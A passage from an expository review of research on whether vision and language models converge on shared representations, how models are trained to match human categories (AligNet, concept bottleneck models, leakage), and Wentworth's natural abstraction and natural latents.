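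For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. At k = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001, and most of the matches that remained at the largest sizes were near-duplicates the researchers had missed. The size of the set cannot fully explain the drop, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the large sets. When Koepke and colleagues let k grow with the set, always covering 1% of the pictures, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 neighbours, a very broad category.

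The relation to ability also depended on this choice. With a million pictures, better language models no longer shared more neighbours with DINOv2 at k = 10, though they did at 1%. Koepke and colleagues then repeated the original experiment with 55 language models, including recent ones. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or common sense, but on tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models scored higher without becoming more similar to DINOv2. The vision models did not change in this comparison, so it doesn't show what would happen if both kinds improved together.

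Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, which might explain the low overlap. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Longer captions increased the overlap, but only up to 100 to 250 words. They also correlated the two models' lists of distances between pictures, a method called *representational similarity analysis*. When they compared only the class averages, the correlation between vision and language was 0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. When they compared all the pictures, the correlation between vision and language was only 51–58% of that between vision models.

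They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They compare the models to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a species perceives it, such as through heat for a tick or echoes for a bat. The evidence for shared categories is good, but it is less clear that the models disagree mainly within those categories. Among pictures of the same class, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement among vision models, about the same proportion as for the class averages.

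An experiment by Schnaus and colleagues also supports the idea of shared categories. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes how they matched ten classes of pictures to ten words using only the similarities within each set, with no examples of which picture went with which word. In the best cases, they matched all ten correctly. The method classified individual pictures correctly 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. So similarities alone carry enough information to identify which group of pictures shows cats, at least when there are few groups and they are quite different.

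### Neighbours, trees and distances

Gröger and colleagues had compared a local measure with global ones. In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues pointed out that the local measure, neighbour overlap, also depends only on which items are close, while CKA, a global one, depends on numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* introduced a global measure based on the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common, ignoring the links' lengths.

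In the example with five pictures, both networks produce the same tree, a chain from cat to fox to lizard to fern to moss. The tree overlap is therefore 4/4 = 1, although the neighbour overlap is 0.8. Across 204 pairs of real vision and language models, tree overlap generally rose with model size even after Gröger and colleagues' correction, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

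You and colleagues then required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well. They gave each shared link the weight

w = exp(−|log dA − log dB| / τ),

where dA and dB are its lengths in the two networks, each relative to that network's typical distances, and τ now sets how much disagreement they tolerate. With τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one network counts for about 0.39 instead of 1. At this setting, 39% of the neighbour score and 35% of the tree score remained. At τ = 0.01 less than 6% of either remained, and the increase with model size became weaker as the requirement became stricter. On this evidence, models are converging on which items belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart things are. But You and colleagues used the same 1,024 pictures, so Koepke and colleagues' objection about sparse sets applies to their result too.

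*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argues that these studies disagree largely because they test criteria of different strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. Two networks that agree on every distance must agree on the order of the distances, and if they agree on the order, they must have the same neighbours and the same tree. The reverse does not hold, and agreement on either neighbours or the tree does not guarantee agreement on the other. The Platonic hypothesis, taken strictly, is about distances, the strongest of these criteria. Its main evidence is about neighbours, one of the weakest, and two models can share many neighbours without sharing one picture of the world.

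Shi and colleagues also found a weakness in the tree measure. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the five-picture example, three of the four links in each tree are of this kind. In the real models, they made up about 88% of the shared links, so tree overlap mostly repeats neighbour overlap at k = 1. The remaining links agreed more often than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size. That leaves little support for You and colleagues' claim of global convergence.

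Shi and colleagues agree with much of what Koepke and colleagues found on the larger picture sets. They attribute the falling overlap at least partly to a change of scale, since a picture's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a large set than in a small one. In their own test, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. This fall still counts against the strict hypothesis, because two identical representations would agree at every scale.

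### Whether the correction removed a real trend

Shi and colleagues' most important objection is to the correction for size. The chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer because it depends on how many directions the points actually spread out in. Gröger and colleagues corrected the highest score over all pairs of layers, and Shi and colleagues found that the resulting threshold reflects the layers with the highest chance level. Those may not be the layers that produce the best real score.

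Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.5 and the highest chance level among its layers is 0.4. Its corrected score is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. A larger model has a best score of 0.6, but one of its layers has a chance level of 0.55, so its corrected score is 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11. The correction therefore puts the larger model behind the smaller one. If the best-scoring layer in each model had a chance level of only 0.1, correcting at those layers would give 0.44 and 0.56, and the larger model would stay ahead.

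Shi and colleagues found something similar in real models when they measured the rank correlation between CKA and language model size in four families.

| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they chose a layer in advance and corrected the score at that layer, the trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

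That seems right, though their evidence doesn't establish convergence either. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically reliable trend. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the numbers. With Huh and colleagues' preparation, which cuts off extreme values, the trends for BLOOMZ at a middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without the cut-off, they were −1.00 and −0.92. So a technical choice with no obvious connection to the world or to human concepts can reverse even the convergence of neighbours that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction.

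Vision and language models disagree about which pictures are more alike, and a difference in scale doesn't explain the disagreement. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting a curve from one model's distances to the other's. Allowing any rising curve, which would correct for a difference in scale, explained almost nothing more than a straight line did.

More data does not always bring two networks closer together either. Shi and colleagues studied linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their inputs and rebuild them using only weighted sums. With plain gradient descent, none of 500 pairs of runs agreed closely on distances even in the limit of unlimited data, because the random starting weights permanently affected the result. Adding an inductive bias, in this case a penalty on large weights, made the runs agree reliably.

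### Whether the shared structure is human

If models converge, their shared picture of the world might still differ from people's. The vision models that picked the cat rather than the starfish as the odd one out differed from people in similar ways. Convergence among models is therefore evidence about human concepts only if someone also compares the models with people.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, give the most detailed evidence that the shared part is recognisable to people. For each of 162 vision models, they broke down the similarities between 22,248 pictures of objects into 50 dimensions. One dimension might be high for pictures of food and another for a certain texture. They then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models, and asked people to look at the pictures that scored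 highest on 1,059 of the dimensions. People found no common theme in 78% of the least widely shared dimensions, but in only 4% of the most widely shared. About 80% of the most widely shared dimensions reflected a recognisable kind of object or concept, sometimes along with a similar appearance. Models with more of these shared dimensions were better at predicting human similarity judgments and activity in a part of the macaque brain that responds to objects.

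But the dimensions that models did not share affected which images each model treated as similar just as much as the shared ones did. A typical vision model therefore combines groupings that people recognise with many that they don't. Neither size nor performance explained which dimensions were shared, which counts against the idea that larger and better models will automatically drop the unshared ones.

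Models trained on language seem closer to people. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Du and colleagues of 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments that people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 made about 1,854 objects. Du and colleagues derived 66 dimensions from each set of judgments. The models' dimensions corresponded strongly to the human ones, and many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as one for animals.

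Ramidi and Scharp doubt that such results reveal a deeper reality. All the data come from people on Earth, who chose what to photograph and write about, so different models may simply be learning the same human habits. Huh and colleagues concede a related point, that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Human influence is therefore a serious rival to the Platonic hypothesis as an explanation of convergence. It is partly good news for the more practical aim of matching human concepts, because models that learn human habits will learn many human categories. But it gives no reason to expect a match on subjects that people have rarely photographed or described.

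### What brain data add

Researchers can also compare models with brains. They record brain activity while people look at pictures, treat each pattern of activity as a point, and compare the arrangement of these points with a model's. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) compares vision models with functional MRI scans, which track brain activity through blood flow. Models that matched the scans more closely were also more similar to one another and performed better on new data. This would happen if good models and brains were converging, but also if both responded to the same obvious features of the pictures.

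Such comparisons can build the model's way of arranging things into their results. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) avoids this by recovering a common space directly from different people's brain data, and uses models only to check it.

Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, compared 14 networks from five families, all trained on EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. They used recordings from six people who each watched 180 minutes of the television series *The Big Bang Theory*. Networks that held more information about general features of the EEG signal were more similar to networks from other families, but larger networks were not consistently so. The more informative networks were also more similar to language models on CKA, but not consistently on neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues found the reverse for vision and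 language. With so few people and networks, the contrast may not mean much, but it is another case where the result depends on the measure. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that nothing guarantees in advance that a given measure captures a psychologically meaningful structure.

A model that closely matches brain data might still not match a person's concepts. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) compares eight people's brain scans with their judgments of how similar 100 pictures were. The average correlation was only 0.146. It rose to 0.198 when the researchers replaced the measured activity with the predictions of a model trained on each person's scans, probably because the predictions contained less noise. Differences between people in their brain activity did not correspond to differences in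 their judgments. For anyone who wants a machine to group things as people do, people's judgments are therefore better evidence than their scans. The low correlations don't show that concepts have no basis in the brain, because scans are noisy and record far more than a judgment of similarity.

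## Training models to use human categories

Researchers can train a model to use human categories instead of waiting for it to learn them by itself. The training needs to add only what ordinary models don't already get right.

### Boundaries and typical examples

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with the results of three psychology experiments from the 1970s. The experiments cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and record each item's *typicality*, which is how good an example of its category people consider it. People rate an orange as a typical fruit and a squash as a less typical one.

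Shani and colleagues first tested whether the models separate the human categories. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort each model's representations of the items into as many groups as people use. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories, the models averaged about 0.45 at the input layer and about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, a small model by current standards, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times its size.

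Shani and colleagues then tested typicality by measuring how close each item lay to the name of its category, for example "robin" to "bird", and comparing the resulting order with people's ratings. For most text-generating models, the rank correlation was below 0.15, while BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best also did worse on typicality than the input layer. So the models put most birds together, but they don't place the robin nearer the centre than the penguin, as people do. This finding concerns where words lie inside a model, and a model might still answer correctly if someone asked it which bird is more typical. The tests also required access to the models' internal numbers, so they could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

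They explain the mismatch as a difference in how models and people compress information. Their measure adds two costs for a way of sorting items X into groups C:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group).

I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. If |X| is the number of items and |c| the size of a group, it equals

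log₂|X| − (1/|X|) × Σc |c| log₂|c|.

Shani and colleagues set β to 1. Suppose a model places a salmon at 0 on a line, a whale at 1, a cow at 4 and a horse at 5. Grouping the whale with the salmon and the cow with the horse takes 1 bit and has a spread of 0.25, for a total of 1.25. Grouping the whale with the cow and the horse, as biologists do, takes 0.81 bits but has a spread of 2.17, for a worse total of 2.98.

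The groups that k-means found in the models always scored better on the formula than the human categories did. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour compact categories, while people keep richer, less efficient ones that help them reason flexibly. But the comparison puts the human categories at a disadvantage, because k-means looks for groups with a small spread and the formula measures that spread in the model's own space. The low correlations with typicality are better evidence of a real difference, because they don't depend on this formula.

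### How AligNet works

Vision models such as ViT-B, which placed lizards near plants, have a related weakness. In both cases, the models match people's answers more closely than they match people's judgments of similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues developed a method called AligNet to correct this in vision models.

The human data come from people choosing the odd one out of three pictures, which shows which two they consider most similar. The THINGS dataset contains millions of these choices, but as Lampinen and Greff explain, they involve only a few thousand images. Large models trained directly on so few images quickly overfit to them and forget many of their earlier skills. AligNet therefore uses the human choices to train one model, the *teacher*, which produces training data for other models.

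The teacher is a large vision model whose weights stay frozen. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained only a linear adjustment to its representation of each picture:

x′ = Wx + b.

The similarity sij of two pictures is the inner product of their adjusted representations. The probability that picture k is the odd one out depends on how similar the other two are:

P(k is odd) = exp(sij) / [exp(sij) + exp(sik) + exp(sjk)].

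If the similarity is 2 for the fox and the cat, 1 for the fox and the starfish, and 0 for the cat and the starfish, the starfish is the odd one out with probability 0.67, the cat with 0.24 and the fox with 0.09. Training adjusts W and b until these probabilities are close to those estimated from the human choices. Using probabilities preserves information about how hard people find each triplet. A penalty on W discourages large changes, so pictures mostly keep their old neighbours. On new triplets from THINGS, the teacher agreed with people 61.7% of the time, and the highest agreement that could be expected of any model was about 66.7%.

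Next, Muttenthaler and colleagues used the teacher's representations to sort ImageNet's images into broad clusters. They formed triplets of two images from one cluster and one from another, and had the teacher assign probabilities to each triplet. This produced millions of synthetic judgments about a million images. Finally, they trained other vision models, the *students*, to give the same probabilities. All of a student's weights could change, but a penalty kept them near their original values.

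To test the students on real judgments, the researchers collected a new set called *Levels* from 473 people. It has three kinds of triplet.

| Pictures in the triplet | Models before AligNet | Models after AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

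The largest gains were on broadly different categories, where the students agreed with people more often than people agreed with one another. This is possible because the human figure compares one person with the majority of the others, while the model's figure compares the model with the majority. If 62% of people pick the same picture in every triplet, a randomly chosen person agrees with the most common choice 62% of the time, but a model that always predicts that choice agrees 100% of the time. So 62% isn't an upper limit, and the students still missed about a third of the majority's choices. Some of those misses were probably unavoidable, because the most common choice depends partly on chance when only a few people judge a triplet.

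The student models also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. On the broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. In ViT-B, the representations of lizards moved away from those of plants and towards those of other animals.

Lampinen and Greff write that the student models came to follow the human hierarchy of categories without explicit supervision. Nobody gave them the hierarchy, but they received plenty of indirect instruction, because the clusters determined which pictures appeared together and the teacher's probabilities already reflected human groupings. The students' representations also became more similar to one another, which is not surprising because they all learned from one teacher. Their convergence is therefore not evidence for the Platonic hypothesis.

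Models with more human-like similarities also did better on other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested how well the models classified new pictures when given one labelled example of each class. Performance improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. The models also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups of a category than the training pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify and people find easier, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains are good reason to think that human groupings carry useful information about the world, at least for the kinds of objects that people name and photograph.

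### When the same pictures go together differently

AligNet gives each picture one position, but people's judgments of similarity depend on the situation. The psychologist Amos Tversky used this to argue against treating similarity as distance. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart could go with the canoe because both are vehicles, or with the dog because both pictures show an animal. When a picture of a deer accompanied the three, people chose the canoe as the odd one out.

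Born and colleagues model this by letting a context picture c change how much each direction in the space counts:

s(i, j | c) = xi · Ac xj.

A small network computes the table of weights Ac from the context picture. With a deer as context, the weights make pictures of animals more similar and pictures of vehicles less similar. An AligNet version of DINOv2 predicted 57.7% of the human choices without further training, 59.8% after a fixed adjustment and 68.7% when the context could change the similarities. The other models improved by about as much, whether or not they had been trained with AligNet.

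The way the data were constructed makes the size of this gain hard to interpret. In the original experiment, people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues turned each trial into triplets of the two chosen pictures and one rejected picture, with the central picture as context. The "odd one out" is therefore always a picture that the participant had judged less like the context, so a model that never sees the context lacks information that determined the answer. Participants were also never asked whether the two pictures they chose resembled each other. The result still shows that one fixed map of similarities leaves out information that people use.

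Another experiment brought vision models closer to people without using human similarity judgments. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) suggest that human representations are organised as they are because people constantly have to learn new distinctions from a few examples. To imitate this, they needed thousands of categories, which they obtained with a *sparse autoencoder*. This network breaks another network's activity into many units, only a few of which are active for any one picture. When they applied it to the vision model CLIP, it produced units for categories such as small animals and fabric items.

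In each round of training, a program picked one of 7,251 such categories without identifying it to the network. The network received 120 pictures one at a time and predicted whether each belonged to the category. It received the correct answer for each picture only when the next one appeared, and could do well only by inferring the category from this feedback. Demircan and colleagues then used only the network's first step, a linear adjustment of each picture's representation, to predict human choices. The adjusted representations predicted these choices better than the unadjusted ones did on THINGS and in almost every comparison on Levels.

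A control network trained on the same categories had a separate output for each one, so it never had to work out which category was in use. Its representations usually matched human choices less well, which suggests that having to learn new categories quickly improves the match beyond what knowing many categories does. The kind of category also mattered, as the match was generally worse when the tasks came from CLIP's individual internal numbers or from an earlier layer that responds more to textures and parts.

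The experiment does not show that learning to learn is enough to produce human categories. CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, so some human categories were probably in the tasks from the start. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks depend on the concepts CLIP can represent.

### Putting named concepts in the middle

AligNet changes the distances between pictures but doesn't give any internal variable a name. In a *concept bottleneck model*, the names come first. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for deep networks. One part of the model, g, computes a list of named concepts from an input x, and another part, f, computes the answer from those concepts alone:

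ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

One of their models grades arthritis in X-rays of the knee. It first predicts ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then predicts the severity from them. Another identifies 200 species of birds from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and the shape of the beak. The training data must include the right value of each concept as well as the right answer. In one version, the two parts learn together by minimising

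error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. On a scale of severity from 0 to 3, the knee models had a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. The bird models misidentified 20–24% of the pictures, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues then trained linear probes to find the same concepts in ordinary networks, and these got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. If people already know which concepts they want a model to use, it is better to train the model on them than to look for them afterwards.

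The design also lets a person correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the bone-spur value, and f computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the concept values in their data. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the knee grades from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they set λ very low, the model's variables no longer closely matched the concepts they were named after, and the corrections slightly increased the errors.

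A successful correction is a limited form of agreement under intervention, because it changes a variable in the model and not in the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Entering the true amount of swelling could make the model's grade more accurate, but reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

Training with named concepts can also make a model less likely to rely on the background, as the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow did. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto a particular type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, and the bottleneck models got 48–50% wrong. The bottleneck models did better because many species share a wing colour, so each colour appeared against many backgrounds in training. Their error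 rate of nearly 50% means that the background still had a considerable influence on their predictions.

### How concept scores leak

A bottleneck model usually represents a concept by a score between 0 and 1, or by an unrestricted number, and either can carry more information than a yes or no. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a network to score pictures on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", using a set that contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct labels were always "no" and carried no information. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the scores carried no information.

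This happens because the score depends on how far a picture is from the boundary of the concept. For example, a 9 may look a little more like a 4 than a 0 does and so get a slightly higher score. The second network can learn to use these differences. This *leakage* occurred even though the first network had never been trained on the odd-or-even task. A person looking at the scores would conclude that being a 4 or a 5 helped determine the answer, although it never did in these data.

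A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent properties were present, but Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model labels for only two of them. When those two disagree, the answer depends entirely on the third. They measured success by how often a model ranks a "yes" case above a "no" case. A network given only the true values of the two labelled properties scored 0.875. The bottleneck model scored 0.999 because its two scores also encoded information about the third property. Adding an unlabelled variable for the missing property did not reliably help, since the variable often failed to represent it. Replacing scores with a strict yes or no does not fully solve the problem either, because a large enough set of yes-or-no concepts, even meaningless ones, can encode a lot of information about the input.

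A model's accuracy does not reveal leakage, the extra information that its concepts carry. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduces scores for leakage and compares pairs of models that perform about equally well but leak to different degrees. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a simpler test, which is to shuffle the concept labels among the training pictures and train the model again. The shuffled labels carry no information about the pictures, so a model that still answers well must be getting its information some other way. The paper's new design showed no sign of leakage on this test, while an older one leaked strongly. Leakage is therefore avoidable in at least some cases where the list of concepts is complete.

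Concept lists are often incomplete, however. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that preventing leakage in such cases, so that the model can use only the named concepts, can make its answers much less accurate. Some designs therefore add an unlabelled channel to carry whatever the concepts miss. This raises the question of whether people can still correct the model.

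*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting only some of a model's concepts can make its answer worse. Suppose a model grades a knee by adding one point for bone spurs and one for a narrowed joint. If the knee has spurs but no narrowing and the model predicts the reverse, its two mistakes cancel out and the total of 1 is correct. A radiologist who corrects only the missed spurs raises the total to 2, which is wrong. An unlabelled channel can create the same problem if it has learned to compensate for the model's usual mistakes, because it goes on compensating after someone corrects them.

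Earlier work had proposed two conditions under which leakage would be harmless. The extra channel should contain everything relevant that the named concepts miss, and the information about each named concept should stay in that concept's own score. Verghese and colleagues proved that corrections can still do any amount of harm when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds almost exactly. In their experiments, incomplete lists of concepts were associated with more harm. Training a model to do well when a person has corrected every concept did not reliably prevent harm when only a few were corrected, which is what a busy radiologist would do. Penalizing the model whenever one more correction increased its error reduced the harm substantially.

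*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of scores with a written caption. Adding one suitable concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. But the experimenters chose the concept that ranked highest for the correct class, which comes close to giving the model the answer.

### A concept that nobody put on the list

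People can't label a concept they haven't thought of. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for signs that a concept is missing. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other, but going down into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both. The two distances make sense together only after the traveller adds a third concept, depth.

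Parisini and colleagues call a concept like depth *frustrating*. In their definition, two named concepts r and l, and a direction j that a sparse autoencoder has found in the model, form a frustrated triple if

sign(Zrl) ≠ sign(Srj × Slj),

where Z is the similarity between the two named concepts and S is the similarity of each to the unnamed direction. If both named concepts go up with j, or both go down with it, one would expect them to go up and down together. The triple is frustrated if they go in opposite directions instead. The similarities give more weight to directions that affect the model's answer, and the method did not detect frustration without this weighting.

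In simulations, frustration made bottleneck models less accurate and distorted the relations between their named concepts. Parisini and colleagues then tested two real tasks, the first of which was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both go with strong sentiment, so sentiment intensity is the frustrating concept. The second task was telling gulls from terns, with wing pattern as the frustrating concept. In both tasks, adding the frustrating concept to the named concepts reduced the measured frustration between the other two.

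This evidence is modest because the results barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.0488) and the researchers chose triples they already knew to be frustrated. They showed that the measure responds to a known missing concept, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. Frustration is also a hint about where to look for a missing concept rather than a strict contradiction, since strong sentiment can go with both praise and blame. Even so, a bottleneck model that performs well on every listed concept may rely on a distinction missing from the list, and more training on the same labels would not name it.

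### Whose categories

All these methods need a human standard, but people don't fully agree on one, as their answers in Levels show. Koh and colleagues settled disagreements about birds by majority vote. If the data described more than half of the crows as having black wings, they recorded black wings for all crows. This makes training easier, but the data no longer shows which crows had wings of another color.

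AligNet's probabilities preserve more of the disagreement, but they don't show whether a hundred people are each unsure or two groups of fifty are each certain of opposite answers. This hardly matters for a tool that sorts holiday photographs. It matters more if the groups differ systematically, as people from different cultures sometimes do. When the psychologists Li-Jun Ji, Zhiyong Zhang and Richard Nisbett asked students which two of three things went together, such as a monkey, a panda and a banana, Americans were more likely to pair the two animals and Chinese students were more likely to pair the monkey with the banana, which monkeys eat. A model trained on the average of the two groups' answers would learn similarities that fit neither group. Muttenthaler and colleagues list variation between individuals and cultures among the limits of their work, and add that copying human judgments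 perfectly may not be desirable, because people make mistakes and contradict themselves.

One alternative is to use a standard that a community has written down. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) compares models with published hierarchies of concepts, such as a dictionary's or a classification of diseases. The method adds up the probabilities a model gives to related answers. If a model splits its probability between "rose" and "tulip", the total for "flower" is still high, so the model is uncertain only about the species. If it splits its probability between "rose" and "motorcycle", the hierarchy doesn't explain the uncertainty. Most of one image classifier's mistakes were of this second kind, often because it had grouped things by colour.

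Boggust and colleagues concede that such a hierarchy may not match the concepts in any one person's head. It can also be wrong. Four medical experts who used the method to examine a set of hospital records found that the records did not always classify diseases by the World Health Organization's standards. They also found known faults in the disease hierarchy, some of which the organisation had recently corrected. A model trained to match the old hierarchy exactly would have learned those faults too. If the model had kept the details of each case, someone could still work out the new categories from them.

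## When one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

A machine can keep its own categories if someone can compute the human ones from its variables, but Quine's arguments give reason to doubt that anyone can rely on such a translation. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* that a person's and a network's ontologies could differ so much that no faithful mapping between them exists, although he doesn't expect this. He has looked for conditions in the world that would rule it out.

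### The natural abstraction hypothesis

People rarely need to know much about a thing to predict its effects elsewhere. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) gives the example of a gear. It consists of a huge number of jostling atoms, but an engineer needs only its angle to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Countless things might affect the speed of a sled, including the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets a consistent speed. In a box of gas, collisions magnify any small uncertainty about the molecules until their exact positions can't be predicted, while the total energy stays the same.

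Wentworth generalised from such cases to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which he divides into three claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of minds and learning systems use approximately the same summaries.

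If all three are true, a machine that learns to predict the world well will probably acquire concepts like *tree* and *car* without anyone teaching it those concepts. This would help with alignment because people care about trees, cars and other people rather than arrangements of particles.

Each claim could be false even if the others are true. Gears and gases are good evidence for abstractability, but little evidence that everyday concepts are summaries of this kind. Wentworth's later work with David Lorell concerns convergence and replaces the loose idea of a summary with two exact conditions.

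### Independence and entropy

*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* describes a field of tulips and sunflowers. The tulips are red and less than a metre tall, while the sunflowers are yellow and mostly taller than 1.5 metres. Someone who learns a plant's colour can therefore make a good guess at its height. But someone who already knows that the plant is a tulip learns nothing more about its height from its colour. Colour and height are *conditionally independent* given the species:

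P(colour, height | species) = P(colour | species) × P(height | species).

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable Y it is

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has 0.08 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The *conditional entropy* H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after someone learns X. It is zero exactly when X determines Y. In the field of flowers, H(species | colour) is zero because only tulips are red, but H(height | species) is above zero because tulips vary in height.

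### Two conditions on a latent variable

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X1 and X2. They assign the same probability to every combination of observations and agree on where one part ends and the other begins. Each explains the relation between the parts with a latent variable, A for Alice and B for Bob, and the two variables may be quite different.

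Let X1 and X2 be the detailed states of two chunks of gas, some distance apart in a container that has settled to an even temperature. Each chunk contains an enormous number of molecules. If the molecules in one chunk are fast, those in the other are more likely to be fast too. Alice explains this by the temperature. Bob has no word for temperature and explains it by the speed of sound in the gas.

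*Mediation* requires the parts to be independent given the latent:

P(X1, X2 | A) = P(X1 | A) × P(X2 | A).

Once Alice knows the temperature, examining the molecules in one chunk won't help her predict those in the other. *Redundancy* requires each part alone to determine the latent:

A = f1(X1) = f2(X2).

Alice can calculate the temperature almost exactly from either chunk. A *natural latent* is a variable that contains all the information the parts share and nothing that only one of them has.

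Many variables meet only one of the conditions. The rolls of a loaded die are independent given its bias, but no single roll reveals the bias. Conversely, every small patch in a picture of a bicycle may reveal the paint colour, but if the patches also share the same lighting, they are not independent given the colour alone.

### Why a translation must exist

Suppose that Alice's latent is natural. Bob makes the same predictions as Alice, so he also expects the two chunks always to indicate the same temperature. Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so the chunks are independent given its value. If some value left two temperatures equally likely, the chunks would indicate different temperatures half the time, just as two coin tosses differ half the time. But the chunks always indicate the same temperature, so each value of Bob's latent must correspond to a single temperature, which makes temperature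 a function of his latent. The function is simple here, since the temperature of an ideal gas is proportional to the square of the speed of sound in it.

The same argument works for any latent Bob might use that satisfies mediation, because a variable that explains the relation between the two parts must contain all the information they share.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Suppose Alice has a latent that satisfies mediation, and wants a guarantee that she could compute it from Bob's latent, whatever Bob's turned out to be. Bob might use X1, which satisfies mediation trivially because someone who already knows X1 learns nothing about X2 from hearing X1 again. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X1. Bob might also use X2, so Alice's latent must be a function of X2 too, which is the redundancy condition. Without further assumptions about Bob, natural latents are the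 only ones with this guarantee. A reader of the forum version of *Natural Latents* pointed out why the proof has to assume that Alice's latent satisfies mediation. Otherwise it could be a constant, which she could compute from any latent Bob used, even though it explains nothing.

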